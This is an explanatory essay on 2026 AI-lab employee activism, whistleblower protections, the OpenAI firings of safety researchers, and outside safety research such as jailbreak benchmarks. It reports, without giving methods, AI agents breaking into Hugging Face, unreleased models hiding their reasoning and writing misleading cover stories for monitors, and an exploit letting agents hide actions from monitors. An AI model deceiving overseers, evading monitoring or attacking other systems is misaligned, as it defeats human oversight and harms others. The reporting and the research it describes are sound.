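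In February 2026 Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, and staff at rival companies took its side. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*, more than 100 Google AI employees wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist. They wanted Google to draw the same lines for its Gemini models as Anthropic had drawn for its own: no surveillance of American citizens, and no autonomous weapons without human oversight. Separately, 175 Google employees and nearly 50 at OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked the leaders of the companies to stand together in refusing those uses. (These are counts from the campaign's first days.)

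The open letter's title describes its tactic. If the Pentagon could get from another company what Anthropic had refused to provide, Anthropic would lose a customer without protecting anyone. Signatures from employees at two rivals make it a little harder for either company to undercut the other.

Altman told his employees that OpenAI was working on its own Pentagon contract with the same safety guidelines Anthropic wanted, and that he hoped other companies could use the same solution. Dean had already spoken in support of Anthropic's position. The staff were asking for something at least some of their leaders said they favoured, so it is hard to credit the letters with much influence. At most, they were a warning to both companies that looser terms would cause trouble with staff. A later section covers the contracts.

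### July to September 2026

The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July with more than 1,100 signatories, mostly employees of AI companies. Its organisers must have collected the names before publishing, so nobody had to go first in public. Its central request, quoted in Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown*, is that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", which means using AI systems to build better ones. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented the letter as a call to slow down, but it requests only the means of doing so and leaves open when to use them.

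The letter is an indirect lever, because it asks a government to act, but it also showed signatories how many colleagues shared their worries. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni put the number of signatories at OpenAI at 394 and credit their co-author Jasmine Wang with coining the term "pacing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, so he had publicly endorsed the idea six weeks before the events that supposedly forced him to.

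After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, nine people told the New York Times that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had met to discuss what to do. Many of the employees agreed that the industry was building AI too fast.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had joined earlier that year because of its reputation for safety. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reproduces the thread in which he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it very well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to reach superintelligence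 first. He was optimistic about agreements between American companies and urged researchers who stayed to consider calling for different conditions.

Coxon's colleagues had heard this before. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon publicly and kept his job. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, though he thought the risk from present models was low. Julie Steele at OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch at Google DeepMind also spoke up that week. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for regulation, said people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming too alarmist. This looks a lot like the example of the 100 researchers after somebody has gone first.

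Some of the organising became more formal on 10 September, when Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers collectively hold a company to its safety commitments. She encouraged people still in their jobs to ask how they could use their leverage there. Six people told the New York Times that some employees were urging top executives to pause development. The same week, Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that the company was willing to slow down alongside rival labs. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until the industry had widely recognised safety standards.

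On 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", a title that echoed the July letter. He wrote that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models' capabilities. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026), a hostile account, quotes him as insisting that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon endorsed the call.

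### Did the employees cause the change?

The timing supports the employees' claim. Amodei's essay came four days after Coxon resigned, and Altman spoke to his staff within the same week. Participants also say executives were under pressure in those days. Researchers and other employees told Curi they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, an independent auditing bill in California.

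But campaigners tend to overrate their part in getting what they wanted. OpenAI's spokesperson told Curi that the company's policy positions ultimately follow from what it sees in its own technology. OpenAI isn't neutral either, since admitting that it gave way would encourage more letters.

The best evidence that OpenAI's staff can influence its leadership comes from a smaller matter, the political donations of its president, Greg Brockman. He and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that opposes strong AI safety regulation. In August, *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that OpenAI workers had sided with Anthropic, the company's main competitor, in their own political donations. At the end of September, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give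 more, abandoning the remaining $25 million of his commitment. Employees had warned that the donations could drive talent to Anthropic, according to *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك".. رئيس "أوبن إيه آي" يرضخ لضغوط* (Emarat Al Youm, 2026), an Arabic summary of *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which drew on internal Slack messages.

Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* quotes an internal message in which Brockman gave his reasons. He wrote that the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". Representative Greg Casar, who had campaigned against the super PAC from outside, took the message as proof that progressives' pressure was working. He may be partly right, because the outside campaign made the donations embarrassing to employees. But Brockman mentioned his staff in a message to them,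 and no comparable document has come out about Amodei's essay.

There are at least three other explanations for the essay and for Altman's remarks:

- **The summer's security incidents.** Executives had seen their own agents break into other companies, and might have called for a slower pace if every employee had kept quiet.
- **Planned share listings.** Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company in that position wants to look responsible.
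- **Fear of regulation.** Sources close to the companies told Curi that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable, and were trying to shape the rules instead of just resisting them.

The incidents are the most serious rival explanation, but they may have influenced executives partly by alarming their staff. Coxon said METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had shaken him, and he resigned days after reading it, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Executives had known about the attack since July, but Amodei published his essay only after the resignation, which is modest evidence that they would have responded differently if their staff had been quieter. On the other hand, Musk endorsed the essay too, although the reports of staff organising concern OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, not his company.

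A share listing gives a company a reason to seem careful, but investors also pay for growth, and the New York Times treated the listings as a reason slowing down would be difficult. Fear of regulation explains the choice of policies better than it explains the date of the essay. A company can want slower development and still want very few people to be able to order it. Anthropic had been privately circulating a draft federal bill under which, as Wiblin describes it, only the Commerce Secretary could seek to halt a training run, and only by persuading a single federal court that the danger was imminent.

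The executives also gave up little by making their offer. Amodei had already signed a letter supporting pacing, and Altman offered to slow down only if his rivals did. *C* in the first section's inequality was small, so it wouldn't have taken much pressure to get the offer. The staff probably got the statements made sooner and more bluntly, but there is much less reason to think they changed what the companies trained.

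Dated drafts of the essay would help settle this. If Amodei had a near-final version before 8 September, Coxon can't have prompted it, whereas an executive's message about keeping worried researchers would suggest the opposite. Records of resignations and rejected job offers would show whether the companies had a real retention problem or only feared one. Lawsuits sometimes make such evidence public, as Musk's suit did with Mira Murati's testimony about OpenAI's safety board. Comparing companies that faced similar incidents but very different levels of protest would also help.

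The companies' conduct since then is mixed. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released new models by 19 November, including GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months after OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*) that the company had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Neither statement includes a date or a measure that an outsider could check.

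Many of their employees weren't reassured. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates spoke to Mills for her 24 November article. They said many staff no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models, and some wanted training to stop altogether. Several employees called their executives out of touch with the severity of the risks.

### Leaving or staying

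Coxon's resignation got far more attention than the July letter, although the letter had over 1,100 names on it. Resigning requires a personal sacrifice, and it gives journalists one person to interview. Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley, from opposite ends of the political spectrum, soon called for investigations. Unlike the safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024, Coxon had worked on making models more capable, so the resignation also deprived Anthropic of that labour, though the company can presumably hire another pretraining researcher.

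Coxon lost his inside access when he resigned. In November, Mills's sources could describe unreleased models that hid their reasoning or wrote misleading cover stories for human monitors, but Coxon had been gone for more than two months and could no longer see such things for himself. Employees who resign also lose the leverage of threatening to leave, because a company may give way to keep someone but has no such reason once she has gone.

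Coxon's warning might have had less effect without the people who stayed. An employer can dismiss one person's account as a grievance, but that is harder when its own head of alignment science, in this case Hubinger, says the account is correct. Hubinger might not have spoken so bluntly that day if Coxon hadn't resigned. Protest seems to work best when one or two people draw attention by resigning and a larger number who stay confirm what they say.

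Staying has become riskier, at least at OpenAI, which fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October. The company says they mishandled sensitive information and that it didn't fire them for speaking out. All three dispute its account. In August, Balesni had been promoting a proposal that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He says he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, which few employees get to do with their ideas. The next section covers what the three researchers did and didn't disclose.

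Whoever is right, the firings make collective action harder. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. An employee who would once have signed a letter with 30 others may now want 100, and if enough employees want more co-signers before they sign, the letter will never appear. OpenAI could undo some of the damage by writing down what staff may discuss and with whom, as Korbak and colleagues asked it to.

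### Are the warnings a form of marketing?

Some people suspect that the warnings are advertising, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful, and investors and customers want powerful products. Rules that slow everyone down would also suit the companies already in front. The digital rights group Fight for the Future told the public not to trust the "AI bros" but to take the danger seriously, in a statement carried as Common Dreams' *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, dismissed the fears as a distraction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, but he isn't a neutral judge because Nvidia sells chips to these companies.

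The suspicion has some basis when it comes to executives. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* says that Anthropic appears to have used its progress towards self-improving AI to attract investors, while warning that such AI might escape human control. Anthropic's share sale on 19 November raised more than $81 billion, so the warnings evidently didn't put investors off, and some may have taken them as a sign of future revenue.

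The marketing explanation fits the employees much less well. Coxon wrote that the fear was not a marketing stunt, and that executives and senior researchers tone it down in public and express it more strongly in private. That is only his word, but he gave up a job at a company about to go public, and in November he pledged to donate his equity. A publicity campaign would also be unlikely to accuse the company of acting irresponsibly. Mills's sources said things no marketing department would approve, such as that staff couldn't reliably control the next products. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price before trading opened on the day her article appeared. One morning's share price proves very little, but a publicity campaign would aim to raise it.

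An employee's sincere warning can also help the company sell, because a customer told that a model is "dangerously capable" may hear only "capable". So it makes more sense to check the claim than to guess at the motive, and here the Hugging Face attack is better evidence than anyone's sincerity.

### Does automation weaken the staff?

Staff have leverage because developers depend on their work, but developers are trying to reduce that dependence. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" covers work that Claude directs while people supervise, so the figure doesn't mean that 26% of the work happens without staff. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a reason to treat the figure as rough.

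AI tools that make staff more productive don't necessarily reduce their leverage, so it doesn't follow that staff have lost 26% of it. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers and AI doubles what each of them can do. If the company wants only its old output, it needs 500 people and can lose 400 without falling short. But a company in a race wants all the output it can get, and losing 400 people would still cut its output by 40%, because the tools multiply the work of those who leave as much as the work of those who stay. Individual researchers may even gain leverage for a while, since one who supervises many agents takes more work with her when she leaves.

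Resignations would matter less once agents can do the supervising too, or once chips limit research more than people do. The Center for AI Safety says the companies aim to take humans out of the process altogether. A developer that managed this could lose most of its researchers and carry on, with bad publicity as the main harm. Well before that point, fewer people would see each project, so fewer could object to it.

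Employees who want commitments therefore have a reason to ask for them soon, and to ask for ones that will hold even if the company comes to need its employees less. Google dropped its weapons pledge in less than seven years, even though its staff were still hard to replace. A promise made to researchers in 2026 may have to last after the company stops needing them, and it can do so more easily if it is written into a contract or a law rather than an essay.

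## What can employees disclose, and what does it cost them?

An employee who learns that her company is doing something dangerous can tell her managers or the board, a regulator, an outside evaluator, or the press. American law gives her the most protection when she reports to a government or up her own chain of command, and very little when she talks to an evaluator or a journalist. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026, partly because of what they had said to an outsider and how they had said it.

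### Choosing whom to tell

| Recipient | Legal protection | Speed | Harm if she is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers or the board | Fairly good in California for safety staff who report grave dangers | Hours or days, if they listen | Small: some wasted staff time |
| Regulator | The strongest | Usually weeks or months | Moderate: an unnecessary but mostly private investigation |
| Outside evaluator | Almost none specific to evaluators; depends on the company's permission | Days or weeks, if it already has access | Moderate: it can check first, but secrets may leave the company |
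| Press | Very little in the US; conditional in the EU | Days to publish, longer to change anything | Large: nobody can take back a story or a leaked secret |

Managers can act fastest, but they may have made the decision an employee objects to. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) attributes these claims to a letter by House Democrats, which cites the New York Times. In late October OpenAI said that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead. The people who built those monitors presumably knew about the attack, which makes the test easier, but the two employees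 seem to have been right that better monitoring was worth some delay.

It can also be risky for an employee to go over her managers' heads to the board. In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on its Superalignment team, and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov. Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reported that it wasn't clear what the two had leaked. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, recounts the side of the story Aschenbrenner later gave. By his account, OpenAI's main official reason was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. He had also sent board members a memo criticising the company's security, and he says OpenAI told him the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

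Employees can speak safely to an evaluator if their company has arranged the conversation, and the evaluator can check their claims before anyone acts on them. For three weeks in the summer of 2026, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, tested OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that they interviewed about a dozen of the company's researchers and engineers. OpenAI wanted its staff to answer these questions, but an engineer who later sent out the same answers on her own initiative might have been leaking.

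Journalists can reach everyone at once, but they need specifics, which employees have usually promised to keep secret. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was sympathetic to the OpenAI staff who spoke out in 2024, but remarked that the harms from language models had so far been more funny than terrifying. Readers can easily dismiss a general warning, but an employee who gives details may lose her job.

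### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements forbade departing employees to criticise the company or mention that the agreements existed. Employees could lose their shares if they criticised OpenAI after signing, or if they refused to sign. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and said the shares at stake made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the news site Vox revealed the terms, OpenAI released most former employees from the promise not to criticise it and said it wouldn't cancel anyone's vested shares. Before then, outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee kept quiet because she was satisfied or because she had signed.

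In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

- **No gag agreements.** The company won't forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay.
- **An anonymous channel.** Current and former staff can raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
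- **Open criticism.** Staff can discuss risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
- **A last resort.** The company won't retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had largely met the first request before the letter appeared. Anthropic had used similar clauses in some severance agreements, but said in July 2024 that it wouldn't enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

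The signatories' second request is partly met. OpenAI has a hotline for anonymous reports, and California now requires the largest developers to have an anonymous internal channel. But neither reaches an independent expert organisation, which the signatories wanted.

It is hard to say whether anyone has met the third. On 11 September 2026 Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy that it let him say so. OpenAI dismissed him less than three weeks later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, which quotes the post.

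No frontier developer is known to have accepted the fourth request, which would let employees decide when a company's secrets should become public. A developer that accepted it would have to trust its staff to rarely get this wrong.

### What the law protects in late 2026

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes or breaches of regulations. In California, for example, a general statute protects any employee who tells a government agency or her superiors about something she reasonably believes is illegal. But no general law forbids a company from rushing a safety test or training a model whose reasoning people can't read. An employee who reports either may have no protection under these statutes, however dangerous the conduct is. The "Right to Warn" letter gave this as a reason ordinary protections weren't enough.

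California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, closes part of the gap. Since January 2026 it has forbidden frontier developers to punish certain employees for certain reports, or to make contracts that prevent those reports. It has three main limits:

- **Who is covered:** employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This probably includes most safety researchers, but perhaps not a pretraining engineer who stumbles on a problem.
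- **Which risks count:** a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The model must be able to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must do so by helping to make weapons of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.
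- **Who can receive the report:** the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Evaluators and journalists aren't on the list.

The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe in the danger, so an honest mistake is protected. But a cyberattack that does $300 million of damage and hurts nobody is too small to count as catastrophic under the act. An employee who thinks a model could carry out such an attack would need to find a breach of some other rule to be protected, even if she is right.

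SB 53 also protects covered employees who report that a developer has broken the act itself, which requires large developers, among other duties, to follow their own published safety frameworks. In 2024 former OpenAI employees alleged that GPT-4 had gone into use in India in violation of the company's internal safety procedures. Breaking an internal procedure was not in itself illegal, but if a large developer now broke a similar rule in its published framework, a covered employee could report it as a breach of state law.

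Congress has considered wider protection. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with co-sponsors from both parties. It would cover reports to federal authorities, Congress or the employer about violations of federal law, security vulnerabilities, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. The danger wouldn't have to involve a broken law or meet SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. There is no sign that the bill had passed by the end of October 2026, when House Democrats were still asking Sam Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers.

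The European Union's AI Office, which oversees the most capable models, opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. Since August 2026, the general whistleblower directive has also covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. Unlike SB 53, the directive can protect someone who goes to the press, if she first reported the breach and the authorities did nothing, or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. But the directive requires a suspected breach of EU law, and an engineer in San Francisco may struggle to use it against her American employer.

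Securities law may become more useful as developers sell shares to the public. It already protects employees of listed American companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. If a company told investors that it monitored all its agents and an employee knew that it didn't, the law might protect her for reporting this internally or to a federal agency, even if the poor monitoring itself broke no law.

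### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had all worked on preserving people's ability to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In the summer of 2026, staff at several companies were discussing designs that would make models reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, who was Redwood Research's chief scientist at the time, wrote a draft proposal asking companies not to adopt these designs. Balesni wrote a similar one with colleagues. He says he removed company secrets from it and shared it with Greenblatt after OpenAI had authorised the two to speak.

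Meanwhile OpenAI had made Korbak its technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs. Korbak wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. According to a Wall Street Journal account reprinted by Hindustan Times, security staff suspected Greenblatt of passing on the information and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers' Signal chats with Greenblatt had disappearing messages turned on. A week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

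In a statement on 9 October, printed in full in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI cited the mishandling of sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust beyond what’s outlined in the letter they published". It also said that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics.

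The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed that access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI says the access itself wasn't the problem, but hasn't said what was.

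Neither side disputes that talking to METR was part of Korbak's job, that he and Balesni used disappearing messages, or that Wang opened the email. OpenAI says it hadn't approved Signal for this, and that using Signal wasn't the only reason for the firings. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice across Silicon Valley. They protect secrets if someone steals a phone, but they also destroy evidence that could have cleared him or proved OpenAI right.

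OpenAI's position on METR is less clear. Forlini reports that OpenAI did not link the firings to communication with METR. But KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the mishandling "went beyond" the employees' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was part of the complaint. Some of the confusion may arise because Greenblatt worked for Redwood and was also a METR contractor, so OpenAI and Korbak could be describing the same messages differently.

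Hundreds of other OpenAI employees had signed the July letter on pacing, and the company evidently didn't fire them all, so outspokenness alone can't explain the dismissals. The leak also gave OpenAI an ordinary reason to investigate. But unlike most signatories, the three were at the centre of the company's argument over monitoring, and Korbak and colleagues say that he had worked on finding out why Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Executives could have honestly suspected a leak and still been less forgiving of critics. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who used Signal to talk to outside researchers. If it only warned them, its explanation would look much weaker.

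Under SB 53, if an employee proves that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. Korbak would first have to show that his internal warnings concerned a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. His messages to Greenblatt wouldn't count as protected reports, since neither METR nor Redwood is on the act's list of recipients.

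The three feared that OpenAI would use their firings as a pretext to pull back from METR. It didn't do so openly, and on 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other assessors (covered in a later section). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised in September. Apollo Research, one of the assessors, can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

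On 29 October, 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI to tell them by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. The letter put some pressure on OpenAI to explain itself, but it couldn't make the company rehire anyone.

### How far does the case for secrecy go?

Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret. A thief who learns how a company protects its models may be able to steal one. Details of an unfixed security flaw can help attackers. METR and Redwood, for example, found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. Companies also worry that evaluators working in their offices could carry secrets to rivals, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

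Secrecy about model designs can make AI safer. If rivals learn that a design with less visible reasoning also works better, they may copy it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called The Information's report on Astra "confused", but he worried publicly about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. A leak meant to warn people about such a design could help start that race.

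These arguments are mostly reasons to hide how a system works, and are much weaker reasons to hide how dangerous it is. Suppose a developer's monitor used to catch 90 of 100 planted acts of sabotage and catches only 60 with a new model. If the developer published those two numbers, a rival would learn that something had changed, but not how to build the model. Disclosing the danger without revealing the design is harder when the design itself is dangerous. Anthropic tells staff to share information with METR's embedded evaluators but excludes "model architectures", because of the risk of leaks. An employee worried about an opaque new architecture may therefore be unable to explain her worry to the evaluators.

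The need for secrecy doesn't justify the old exit agreements, since an employee can call a company reckless without revealing how its models work. It is also a weak reason to withhold information from regulators, who routinely handle confidential material. Companies can often let employees talk to evaluators under controlled conditions instead of banning those conversations. During the summer exercise at OpenAI, the METR and Redwood researchers had escorts and used OpenAI's own devices, which never left the building. Those precautions let them examine the company's internal code, which is more sensitive than most of what an employee would need to tell them.

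## What can outside researchers change without a developer's permission?

An outside researcher can buy an account and test a model that a developer sells to the public, without a leak or an agreement to study it. She can also download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and examine its internals on her own computers. Her results may give developers an inexpensive new safeguard or make a problem too embarrassing to neglect. But she can't see how a company trains its models or uses them before release, and the company can ignore whatever she publishes.

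### From publication to adoption

Suppose an outside researcher invents a filter that catches dangerous requests, tests it on an open-weight model and publishes the code. Someone at a developer then has to notice it, repeat the result on the company's own model, and measure how much computing power it uses and how many harmless requests it blocks. Finally, a product team has to agree to switch it on. All of this happens inside the company, so she may never learn where her idea stalled, or whether the company is using it without saying so.

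Outside researchers can more easily get a developer to adopt a test, because the company can run it without changing its product. In 2024 a team based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, published StrongREJECT, a benchmark for jailbreaks. Earlier tests had often counted a jailbreak as a success whenever the model didn't refuse, even if its answer was useless. StrongREJECT also grades whether the answer is useful. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety report it published with the model in August 2025, gives results on a test based on StrongREJECT and cites the original paper.

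Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework draws on outside research. RAND, a research institute, defined five levels of security for AI models, based on how capable a thief each should stop. The framework uses these levels to set how well DeepMind should guard a model with a given dangerous capability. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a public scorecard of nine developers, credited DeepMind for this "RAND-based security-level mapping". The framework doesn't show whether DeepMind's security reaches those levels, and the Future of Life Institute says companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their models.

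In both cases the developer adopted a measurement method, which is much easier than adopting a safeguard that slows a product down. A safeguard that came from outside researchers may also be harder to trace to its source, since a company has little reason to say where its filters came from.

A dataset can also influence a developer that has not chosen to use it. Four of the nine indicators in the Index's section on current harms come from outside test suites, including two from Stanford University. Researchers can run these tests on public models, and the results count towards the company's grade even if it doesn't approve of the test.

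A forecast can influence a company by changing what its executives and staff expect, even though it gives them nothing to install. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, published the scenario *AI 2027* with colleagues in April 2025. It describes in detail AI companies automating their own research. Changes in expectations seldom leave a trace in documents, so a forecast's influence is much harder to check than a benchmark's.

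### Why developers pay attention to jailbreaks

Anyone with an account can look for a jailbreak or check one that someone else has found. A jailbreak is a failure in a named product that customers are currently using, and a journalist can understand it without knowing how the model works. Researchers don't need anyone's permission to publish a jailbreak, and publishing one raises what the developer loses by doing nothing (*L* in the first section's inequality).

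Developers now put visible effort into the problem. OpenAI has published test results, and Anthropic has built "constitutional classifiers", which screen what users ask and what the model answers. Several companies pay outsiders who find flaws, and the Index notes that Meta also pays for reports of flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. It is hard to say how much of this effort comes from embarrassment, because business customers don't want a chatbot that strangers can turn against them, and the companies' own safety frameworks call for safeguards against misuse. But outsiders made the failures public and easy to repeat, so a company couldn't plausibly claim that its safeguards already worked.

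Embarrassment is also a flawed incentive because it rewards a company for fixing the problems people have seen. A developer that blocks 19 of 20 published jailbreaks scores 95% on that list, but it may be no more resistant to unpublished ones. Researchers can partly address this by keeping some tests secret and trying new ones after each fix.

Researchers also have to decide how much to publish. A working jailbreak can help someone with bad intentions until the developer fixes it, so researchers often tell the developer first. This gives the developer time to fix the flaw but reduces the pressure to hurry, unless both sides have agreed on a publication date.

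Few other safety problems are this easy to demonstrate. For example, an outsider who suspects that a developer gives its safety team too few chips has no evidence to show a journalist.

### What scorecards measure

Scorecards are meant to embarrass companies in a similar way over things that nobody can photograph, such as their policies. For the July 2026 edition of its scorecard, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June. It relied mostly on public documents and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the area grades.

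| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score in July 2026 (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

Small changes in these grades mean very little. OpenAI's grade dropped because it fell two hundredths of a point short of a C+, and the report's text still gives it a C+ in one place. The Future of Life Institute had also added two indicators and one reviewer since December. xAI's fall from 1.17 in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) is too large for these factors to explain.

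A developer could object that the graders already disagree with it. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, so a company loses credit for pursuing its main goal. Several reviewers are also well-known advocates of regulation. These are fair reasons to doubt the overall grade, but they don't affect most of the underlying facts. For example, four of the nine companies haven't published a safety framework.

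The institute also has to assume that official reports are truthful, so a company that writes a good policy and ignores it may outscore one that behaves well and publishes little.

### Do companies change because of their grades?

The best candidate for such a change concerns whistleblowing policies. In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports employees who report risks, began a campaign for companies to publish theirs, and more than 35 people and groups signed on. The campaign post, *Call on AI Companies*, recounts that an earlier edition of the Index had pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral had no public policy. That December, Anthropic published a policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) welcomed it but noted that Anthropic hasn't published its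 policies on other kinds of misconduct.

AIWI doesn't claim that its campaign or the Index caused this. It calls Anthropic the first AI company to publish such a policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. But California's SB 53 took effect about two weeks later, so Anthropic had to settle its internal reporting procedures around then. The law doesn't explain why Anthropic made the policy public. Outside pressure may well have contributed to that decision, but a dated internal discussion of the campaign would be much better evidence than the timing.

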